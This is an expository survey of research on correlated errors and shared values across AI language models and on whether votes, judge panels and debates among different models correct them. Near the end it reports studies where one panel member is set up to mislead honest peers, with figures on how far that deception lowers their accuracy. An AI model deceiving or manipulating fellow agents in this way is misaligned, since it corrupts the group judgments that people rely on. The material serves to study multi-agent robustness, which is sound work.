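Many requests have no single right answer, and here too models repeat themselves and each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of every pair of answers using a program that turns text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

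Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, they found that half scored above 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent above 0.8. This weakens the original result but does not eliminate it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

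Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers as falling into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones, so they dispute that description much more than the finding that the answers are concentrated. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 new answers and in 90.2 per cent of a set that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

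These two papers cannot show that models are more alike than people, because neither team asked people for metaphors. They also don't show shared mistakes, since a river metaphor is not a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models resembled one another much more than people did. Rare answers matter for a panel that is supposed to raise objections. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a user can sometimes get an alternative that the models usually don't give.

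### Whether difficulty explains the agreement

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is part of a wider dispute about what counts as agreement by chance. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that programs tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others, even when the programmers work independently. The same applies to language models, and the two main measures only partly account for it.

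Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that two models always get them right, and the other half so hard that both guess among four options. The models share no misconceptions, but they agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. The expected agreement that CAPA calculates from their accuracy is only 43.75 per cent, so it gives a similarity of 0.33. Kim and colleagues' measure handles this case correctly, because when both models are wrong they choose the same answer a third of the time, as expected by chance. But it is misleading if a question has one wrong answer that would attract almost anyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in how tempting the wrong answers are.

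Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg was also an author of the earlier study. They borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, which estimates the chance that a model gets an item right as

Φ(a × ability + d)

where d is higher for easier items, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation left over is what difficulty and ability fail to explain.

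On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some correlation remained, and the models formed two clusters that seemed to depend on who had made them, not on whether they were better at mathematics or reading.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the HELM models are independent, because their method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, the method will classify the affected questions as hard. They demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common. These models appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation emerged only when the researchers added other companies' models. The same happened with 40 simple prediction programs of one type that they had trained themselves. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can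 explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement they regard as innocent.

The largest reported drop is in Zinner's *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), a self-published working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Over 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After a similar adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the shared failures are consistent with the same questions being hard for all the models.

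Several things besides the lack of review call for caution. The two figures are on different scales, and only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. The adjustment also pushes the typical figure towards zero. If 60 out of 100 models miss a question, the method sets the question's difficulty so that the expected number of misses is about 60. The models that did worse than expected then roughly balance those that did better, so the average correlation between models must be near zero, whatever made the 60 fail. In a separate test with ten models and 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between models of different families.

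Two other papers find shared errors after allowing for difficulty in some way. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a group of models with similar overall scores still had a mean correlation of 0.84 across 62 tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses difficult science questions and, before comparing two models, estimates from all the others how tempting each wrong answer is. Pairs that seemed to come from more similar training still chose the same wrong answers more often. Difficulty probably accounts for much, but not all, of the agreement in the large studies.

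### Why a vote fails either way

If the models agreed only because some questions are harder than others, the correlation after adjusting for difficulty would be zero. A large vote would still go wrong on the questions that most of the models get wrong, as in the example of the cleaner's wages. The unadjusted figures are therefore the relevant ones for judging how much a panel will help.

The adjusted figures are instead useful for finding out why models fail together and which would add something to a panel. If two models still share errors after the adjustment, they probably have some history in common, and a third model might do better than either.

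Neither figure shows whether people would make the same mistake, which matters most for correction. These studies measure how hard a question is for models, and their statistics don't distinguish between two possible causes. The evidence may be poor, in which case a human reviewer will struggle too. Or something in the models' training may mislead them, and a person with relevant experience, such as someone who has cleaned houses for a living, may see the answer at once.

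### Why models from different developers resemble each other

Developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on, so most explanations of the similarity rest on indirect evidence. The most common are overlapping training text, similar tuning methods and training one model on another's output. High accuracy may also contribute on its own. A strong model makes few careless errors, and the questions it is still marked wrong on tend to have a tempting wrong answer or a faulty official one, so other strong models will answer them the same way.

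Different models' training data almost certainly overlaps, since all the large developers draw on the public internet, but it is harder to show that this overlap causes shared errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus users had overestimated probabilities more on some topics than on others, in much the same pattern as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated by about 25 percentage points on technology questions. This would be expected if the models had absorbed human biases from human writing, but the correlation is based on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

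Another hint comes from *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which compares models that sort texts into categories. Modern generative models shared errors with each other about 2.2 times as much as with RoBERTa, an older model that does not generate text. The paper suggests that the likely reason is similar data and training procedures. RoBERTa's errors still overlapped with theirs more than twice as much as expected by chance, so either some of the same causes affect RoBERTa or some texts were hard to classify.

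The evidence that tuning makes models more alike is more direct. Many developers release both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, with models of similar accuracy from Meta and the French company Mistral. The CAPA between Falcon3 and Meta's Llama was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the tuned versions. For Falcon3 and Mistral, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. In the study's larger sample, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models. The researchers suggest that developers may have used similar sets of instructions. These results fit with Wu and colleagues' finding that Llama 2's book reviews lost most of their variety in the later part of training.

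Whether a different architecture would help much seems open. They doubt it, but they tested only one, Mamba. The tuned Mamba model was less than half as similar to the Llama and Mistral models as the ordinary Falcon3 was, though its training may have differed in other ways too.

Training one model on another's output is the hardest cause to establish from outside. Jiang and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation for the phrases that different companies' models share. *Three Ceilings* cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues blame it along with shared text and tuning. One case on the HELM leaderboard suggests how close an undeclared connection might be. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated relationship between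 the two. An employer who put both on a panel because they came from different companies would have had little more than two copies of one model on those questions.

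## Whether different models hold the same values

Researchers can count the factual questions that two models both get wrong, but questions of value have no answer key that everyone accepts. Two models might both advise a woman to leave a steady job for a risky one. If that is bad advice, they share an error, but researchers can't count it as one until someone says what makes the advice bad.

### Three standards for a value error

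One possible standard is the developer's stated intention. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, so a researcher can check a model's answers against them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, using requests in which two worthwhile values conflict. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. In a random sample of 1,000 such requests, at least one of the five models gave a forbidden or doubtful answer to 23.9 per cent, and all five did so for 1.1 per cent. If the models had failed independently, all five would have failed on fewer than one request in two million.

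Some of these joint failures may come from the rules rather than the models. They were almost five times as common on requests where the five models gave very different answers, and if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues did find principles in the document that contradict each other. A developer can also be wrong about values. A model that ignores cleaners makes no error by this standard if the company's guidelines ignore them too.

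Another standard is the spread of human judgment. Researchers collect many people's verdicts on a case and check whether a model gives each verdict about as often as people do. If 60 per cent of people think a man may skip his brother's wedding, a model that always approves is 40 percentage points off. This standard allows for honest disagreement and is easy to apply, but it measures how closely a model resembles people, so a model that condemned slavery would score badly in a society that approved of it.

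The most demanding standard is what people would accept on reflection, once they knew the facts and had heard from everyone affected. This comes closest to what Anderson means by correction, but nobody can observe what people would ultimately conclude. Researchers can only approximate it, for example by giving people more time to think. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' decisions with both people's quick, intuitive votes and their more deliberate ones.

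The standards can conflict. If the standard is the spread of human judgment, a model that cares less about loyalty than most people do is in error, but it may still be doing what its developer intended, and people might agree with it on reflection. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) cites Iason Gabriel, who draws finer distinctions among the things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, actual preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values.

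### Ten models with almost the same profile

The most striking evidence that models share values comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They tested ten leading models of 2024 and 2025, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, as follows:

1. They collected 3,000 posts from Reddit, an online forum, in which people asked for advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics.
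2. Two language models wrote possible responses to each post. Each response expressed one of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement or benevolence.
3. The researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 questions with four options each, and every model chose one option per question. One slower model answered only a tenth of them.
4. They calculated how often each model chose each value. These ten numbers are the model's value profile.

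The profiles of every pair of models correlated at between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

A profile is an average over thousands of choices, so two models can have the same profile and still disagree about particular cases. Suppose two models answer a hundred questions, each with a safe option and an adventurous one. One model chooses the safe option on odd-numbered questions and the adventurous option on even-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. Both choose the safe option fifty times, so their profiles are identical, but they disagree on every question. Real models are unlikely to disagree that neatly, but two models whose profiles have a correlation of 0.99 can still disagree about many cases. These disagreements matter for correction because a critic has to object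 to a particular decision.

The comparison with people also exaggerates how much more their values vary than the models' do. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance alone typically moves the share of choices that go to one value by about three percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point for a model that answered all 15,000. When the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order, participants gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time. People's values surely vary more than these models' profiles, but we can't tell from the study how much more.

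When Huang and colleagues averaged the 47 people's choices, most of the contrast disappeared. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. So the models resemble the average person about as closely as they resemble each other, although few individuals are very close to it. Some of the agreement may also come from the options offered. In their sample question, a separated mother learns that her son is about to meet his father's new girlfriend. One option is to arrange a talk with the father about what they had agreed, and another is to remind him of the family's traditions. Most sensible advisers would prefer the talk, whatever their values.

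### A narrower range of reasons

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also uses posts from Reddit. It covers 1,618 dilemmas from a forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 human verdicts and explanations. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, then sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds.

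Models and people mostly appealed to the same values. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also in people's top ten. But the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of mentions by models and only 35.2 per cent of mentions by people. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. The gap is smaller within single dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means that every explanation of a dilemma cites the same value and 1 means that all values appear equally often, people scored 0.57 and models 0.46.

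People normally receive correction from many others, so a population of models would have to replace the whole crowd's range of values. It is therefore fair to compare ten models with thousands of strangers, even though one person asked for a short explanation might also mention only a few favourite values.

The models' verdicts matched people's well when nearly everyone agreed and badly when opinion was divided. For the GPT models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points on average. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would do about equally well on this measure, because the dilemmas were spread evenly from a 50–50 split to full agreement. When people were most closely divided, even the best models often gave mostly one verdict, usually "acceptable". Pooling all ten models reduced the average gap only to 22 points.

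The models could express the rarer values when someone supplied them. Russo and colleagues gave the models short lists of values, drawn from those people tend to mention on the same topic, and told them to judge with those values in mind. The gap fell to 8 points. So the models' narrow range largely reflects their default behavior, but the researchers had to learn from people which values were missing.

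In *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose between two options in 5,728 Reddit dilemmas. GPT-4o had separately labelled the value behind each option. All three models chose options that favoured care and connection less often than any other kind, including those that favoured exploration and personal growth. The main results include no human choices for comparison. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may often have a bad friend, and advice to leave would then reflect their situation more than the model's values. Still, someone who consulted all three models for different perspectives would have found the same leaning in each.

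### Legal judgments without a right answer

Law often requires people to act "reasonably" without defining the term precisely. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), researchers at Duke University asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about reasonable amounts, taking 20 answers from each model. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. On most questions the models' answers were closer together than people's, partly because each model was counted 20 times. For example, nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. On a few questions, including how long the government may detain an immigrant, the models varied more than people did.

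The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers, but on several questions they leaned towards governments and companies:

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |
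| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Judged against human opinion, this looks like a shared value error, but some of it may come from legal knowledge. American law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final removal order, and a model that has read the statute may be repeating that figure. A model that quotes the rule when asked whether 90 days is reasonable is a poor critic of the rule. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. They call these patterns suggestive and want larger studies.

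Models' values may also become more alike as the models get larger, just as their factual errors become more alike as they get more accurate. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues estimated how strongly models preferred some outcomes to others, and found that larger models had more similar preferences. They suspect overlapping training text is the main cause.

### Where models differ

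Other studies find clear differences between developers. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 small misdeeds that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. He used moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one of the loyalty cases, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, and models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings.

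But models from different developers differed mostly in degree. Compared with the average American, most models judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more severely, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Kirgis found that each developer's larger and more capable models were generally further from the human average, and in the same direction. A panel of these models might disagree about how bad disloyalty is, but all of them could still judge it more leniently than most people would. Kirgis used a small sample of questions, and the newest models he tested date from early 2025.

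Zhang and colleagues found disagreement on a much larger scale. They gave 12 models from four developers difficult requests in which two values conflicted. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to prioritise efficiency.

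These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement and, when removing near-duplicates, preferentially kept the ones on which models disagreed. Many requests also came from users who had already made up their minds and pressed the model to agree. Even so, the study shows that models from different developers can give quite different answers when two good values conflict.

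Zhang and colleagues' result need not contradict the near-perfect correlations in Huang and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues compared averages over many choices from fixed lists, while Zhang and colleagues compared freely written answers to single requests. Two models could value honesty equally overall and still differ about whether to write that paragraph for the board. Mixed panels need this kind of disagreement about single cases, but it helps less if every model gives the same consideration too little weight in most cases.

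### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues compared the verdicts and reasons that people and models gave on 500 short moral problems selected from an existing test. Three people from a pool of five judged each problem. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the problems. Pairs of people agreed on 88 per cent, and pairs of these models on 91 per cent.

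For some problems, people and models also chose from a list of moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. For everyday wrongs, this overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two leading models and 0.35 between a person and a model. Compared with two people, two models therefore agreed much more on reasons, and a person and a model agreed less.

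In one problem, someone says he need not pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while the models all said the excuse was morally wrong. This difference in reasons could lead to different verdicts in another case. If a man excuses a broken promise with a morally admirable but irrelevant reason, someone who asks whether the reason is relevant may reject it, while someone who responds to its moral tone may accept it.

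The models also mentioned promise-keeping less than people did in problems about duties and excuses. All five human judges came from broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so some of these differences may be specific to those judges. Also, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and models listed for the same dilemmas. Points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm and benefit than points that only models raised, which were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. This held for every model tested, but the 100 cases compared were selected for having many points that only people seemed to raise. If different models tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, combining their objections will still leave gaps.

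### Three explanations for the agreement

Models might agree about values because they are right, because they learned the same majority view, or because they share a defect. These explanations can overlap. A majority view may be right, and it may also be a defect, as the majority view of slavery once was. It is still useful to separate them, because they lead to different predictions:

| Observation | If the models are right | If they learned the majority view | If they share a defect |
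|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's first opinion differs from what they accept on reflection | Models side with reflection | Models side with the first opinion | Models may reject both |
| People affected by a decision object to it | The models' view survives the objections | It survives only if the majority's view does | Careful listeners reject the models' view |
| Developers train models on different people's writing and ratings | Agreement remains | Each model follows its own majority | Agreement disappears if the cause was in the old data or ratings |

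To see how the last of these tests might work, suppose a developer trained a model only on English writing from before 1750, when few writers condemned the slave trade. If the model defended the trade, that would suggest that this kind of training reproduces the majority view, right or wrong. If it condemned the trade, it would have gone beyond most of its sources, and its agreement with modern models would deserve more weight.

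Much of the evidence fits the majority view. The models' average choices closely match the average of Huang and colleagues' participants, and the values the models mention most are the ones most popular among people. The models match people's verdicts least closely when there is hardly a majority.

But the majority view doesn't explain everything. Kirgis's models moved away from the average American as they became more capable, and the models in the legal study allowed much longer detention than most people did. Kirgis's result could be seen as moral progress by someone who thinks we should value care and fairness above loyalty and authority, or as a bias that developers introduced in later training by someone who disagrees. Distance from the average can't settle this, because moral views that are better than the average may be as far from it as views that are worse.

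The direct way to find out whether models are right is to see which side they take when reflection changes people's minds. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the models agreed with people's quick votes on 62 to 88 per cent of 100 dilemmas, and with the more deliberate votes about as often. These totals don't help much, because the two votes may well match on most dilemmas, and the informative cases are those where they differ. Even in those cases, a slower vote is a weak substitute for reflection, since the voters may not have heard from anyone who would bear the consequences.

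Growing agreement among capable models is therefore weak evidence that they are approaching the moral truth. It would be stronger evidence if the models had learned from different sources, or if they had reached a view that their sources mostly rejected and then successfully defended it against objections from the people it affects.

### How far stated values predict conduct

Many studies of models' values use questionnaires, but models, like people, often don't act on the values they profess. Huang and colleagues gave the ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices in the dilemmas was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Questionnaire scores also differed more between models than choices did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' scores, but its choices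 were almost the same as theirs. So models that describe their values differently may still give much the same advice.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

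When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. Many of the preferences the models had stated when forced to choose were probably too weak to predict anything. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. They declined so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

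Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from theirs. A company that wants its copies to give more weight to cleaners' interests can't safely assume that adding a sentence to the prompt will work.

Even the dilemmas test only a model's answers about what someone should do or what it would do itself. Conduct in the ordinary sense is what a model does when it carries out a task with real effects. Huang and colleagues cite Li, Shirado and Das, who found that models whose written answers avoided open bias still made biased decisions when they acted as agents. To learn how several models would treat the cleaner, an employer could have each one run a realistic payroll for a month when there isn't enough money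 to pay everyone, and see whom it pays last.

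## What panels of different models can correct

Models from different developers share many errors and much of their outlook, but they still disagree about a good many single cases. An employer who consults three companies' models about his cleaner's wages could count their answers, have them mark one another's advice or let them argue. Researchers have tested four main designs:

| Design | What each model receives | What it returns | How the group decides |
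|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | The question | An answer | The most common answer wins |
| Panel of judges | The question and other people's or models' answers | A mark or a preference | By an average or a vote |
| Debate | The question, then the other models' latest answers in each later round | An answer, which it may revise | Usually by a vote after the last round |
| Debate with stored lessons | The same, plus lessons from earlier debates | The same | A separate program checks every answer, and another model turns failures into new lessons |

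### Nine judges with about two votes between them

Kohli gave four tests of 1,000 items each to a panel of nine AI judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the first test, each judge said in one word whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common reply became the panel's answer. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The second test used other sentence pairs, and the third asked which of two explanations was more likely. The fourth, which had its own answer key, asked for the better of two answers to a request.

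| Test | Effective votes, out of 9 | Panel correct | Best single judge correct | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Using the panel's vote would have been better than picking one judge at random. On the first set, the average judge was right 67.5 per cent of the time, 4.5 points below the panel. But the best judge did about as well as the panel on that set and clearly better on the other three tests. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, and few questions about values have them.

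All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first thousand pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the wrong labels on those 51 pairs marked a contradiction where most people had seen none. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs, and about 9 per cent of those answers were wrong.

Most studies of shared errors can't show whether people would get the same questions wrong. Kohli could check this because he had a hundred human labels for every pair. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. So the models shared some mistakes that most people didn't make.

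Kohli then tried several remedies on the first set, with little success:

- **One judge per developer.** He kept the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The three pairs of judges whose errors coincided most all came from different developers, with Claude and Gemini at the top.
- **More reasoning.** When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors coincided more and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent.
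- **More judges.** Five judges already supplied 1.96 effective votes. At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number would count as only 2.6.
- **Fewer judges.** Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any of five other judges also raised it.
- **Unequal votes.** Giving accurate judges more weight closed less than 1 per cent of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

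Across all four tests, the best stable weighting method closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. One such method estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree, without knowing the right answers. It did worse than a plain vote on the first set. This is a natural weakness, since a judge can look reliable when the others share its errors.

Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tests with human labels. The comparison favors people for two reasons. He drew the ten labels at random from the hundred for each item, so his estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to err together, perhaps because they went to the same school. He also counted the human majority as right by definition, so the human figure can't include errors that most people share, which are the errors that matter most with values.

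His tests cover the meaning of sentences and the quality of answers, and a panel's effective number of votes on moral questions could be higher or lower. Judges from different developers do sometimes reach different conclusions. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had models use reference articles to check short biographies written by other models, partly to test whether the writers became less accurate when told to adopt unusual personalities. Google's judge found a clear loss of 7.4 percentage points, but neither of OpenAI's two judges did. The OpenAI judges agreed with each other much more than either agreed with Google's, although one was six times the size of the other. The researchers therefore averaged the OpenAI judges into a single vote before combining it with Google's, so that OpenAI would not outvote Google two to one.

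### Debate compared with a vote by the same models

In their main experiments, Ferreira and colleagues studied debate using 23 small open models from eleven families, in more than 5,500 runs. In a typical mixed team, three different models gave their first answers, debated for two more rounds, and then voted.

A debate of this kind uses nine answers, three from each model. To compare it fairly with voting, the researchers also had each model answer three times without seeing the others' work, and took a vote among those nine answers. They tested both methods with 80 teams on arithmetic, word problems, academic questions and common-sense questions. The teams averaged 88.4 per cent with debate and 89.4 per cent with the vote. This small difference was almost the same on a second set of questions. Debate also takes longer and uses far more text, so these results give little reason to prefer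 it.

On knowledge questions, votes by weak and middling teams sometimes beat their best member's single answer by ten points or more. These gains may not come from diversity, because voting among nine answers from one model also beats a single answer from it, raising average accuracy across the 23 models from 80.4 to 84.8 per cent. Team accuracy mostly followed the strength of the members, from 75.6 per cent for teams of three weak models to 93.7 per cent for teams of three strong ones. After allowing for strength, Ferreira and colleagues found no extra benefit from a wider mix of model families.

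Across all the debates, models changed to a right answer in 7.6 per cent of cases and abandoned a right answer in 4.0 per cent. Most of the benefit came when the models first saw each other's answers, and later rounds added little. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for copies of one model. This is the study's best evidence that different models correct each other more readily than copies do, though the difference may be partly because a wrong majority among different models is often narrower and so easier to overturn.

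Discussion helped the students who tried Moshman and Geil's card puzzle far more than it helped the models here. Hardly any of the students could solve the puzzle alone, whereas the models were right about most questions from the start, which made a vote hard to beat. A shared blind spot is more like the card puzzle, because most members begin with the wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues came closer to this situation by giving copies of each model a set of very hard science questions, on which a single answer was right only 49.1 per cent of the time. Debate scored 54.3 per cent and a vote 54.9, so even there the copies did no better by debating than by voting.

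Stronger models may make better use of debate. Mixed teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate than with a vote, though these models were still small compared with the leading ones. Length limits can distort such comparisons. In long debates, the accumulated text sometimes left a model no room to reply, and the scoring program counted its empty answer as a mistake. With copies of one model, debate at first seemed to score 1.8 points lower than voting, but almost all of that gap disappeared when the researchers gave the models more room.

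Ferreira and colleagues also tested an easier substitute for different models, giving copies of one model different personalities, and found that it lowered accuracy on several tests. Three nearly identical personalities did the most harm, lowering accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points, so the loss came from playing a part at all and not from the variety. Using different models caused no such loss.

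### An honest outsider among copies

A panel's final score doesn't show which members influenced the others, so *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tracks when individual members change their answers. The study starts with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B and 262 hard mathematics problems, then replaces one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

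In a panel of three Llama copies, members changed their answers 12 per cent of the time after first seeing the others' work, and 89 per cent of those changes led to a wrong answer. With the outsider present, the remaining copies changed their answers 42 per cent of the time, and only 35 per cent of those changes led to a wrong answer. By the end of the debate, these copies were right on 71 per cent of problems, compared with 42 per cent in the panel of copies.

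The fall from 89 to 35 per cent came from an increase in changes to the right answer. As a share of all the occasions on which a copy could have changed its answer, these rose from 1 to 27 per cent. Changes to a wrong answer, including those from one wrong answer to another, also rose a little, from 11 to 15 per cent. The outsider made the copies change their answers much more often, usually to the right one.

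The outsider was also a different kind of model, designed to reason at length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its different background from the effect of its skill. A stronger version of the same Llama might have helped just as much. The effect was smaller in other panels. Copies of GPT-4.1 finished at 81 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and 75 per cent without it, although OpenAI made both models. Copies of a very small Llama finished at 44 per cent with a small Google model and 40 per cent without it.

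Nilayam and colleagues also studied panels in which one copy was trying to mislead the others. They looked at problems that every honest member had initially solved, and counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong:

| Honest members and test | Three honest copies | Two honest copies and a misleading one | An honest copy, an honest outsider and a misleading copy |
|---|---|---|---|
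| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The last column includes the outsider's own answers, so a confident outsider could lower the figure just by refusing to change them. That can hardly explain the whole fall from 30.8 to 6.1 per cent in the Llama panels. If the outsider never gave up a right answer and the remaining Llama copy did so as often as before, the figure would still be about 17 per cent, assuming the two original copies gave up right answers independently. It would be higher if they tended to do so on the same problems. The outsider therefore probably helped the remaining copy keep its right answers, although the two columns don't cover exactly the same problems.

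An outsider that is trying to mislead can greatly reduce a panel's accuracy. With one in the panel, the Llama copies finished at 22 per cent accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues calculate that an outsider is worth adding to this panel unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98 per cent. But their calculation uses the share of changes of answer that led to a wrong one, which was already so high among copies that a hostile outsider could hardly raise it. An honest outsider raised final accuracy by about 29 points and a hostile one lowered it by 20, so by that measure the break-even chance is about 59 per cent.

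A member could check the answer to any of these problems by working through the problem again. A model that hears an objection to its values may have no such check, and might resist a good argument or give in to a bad one.

### Unsafe answers and the effect of adding models

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) studied debate on whether to help with requests that could lead to harm, a question closer to values. Three models debated each request over three rounds. Llama Guard, a program trained to recognize unsafe text, then labelled every answer. The results therefore depend on Llama Guard's labels, which matched the researchers' own on 87 per cent of a sample of 315 answers.

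The table gives the percentage of answers labelled unsafe for one trio of small models. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini joined the discussion to ask probing questions, but its contributions did not count towards the results.

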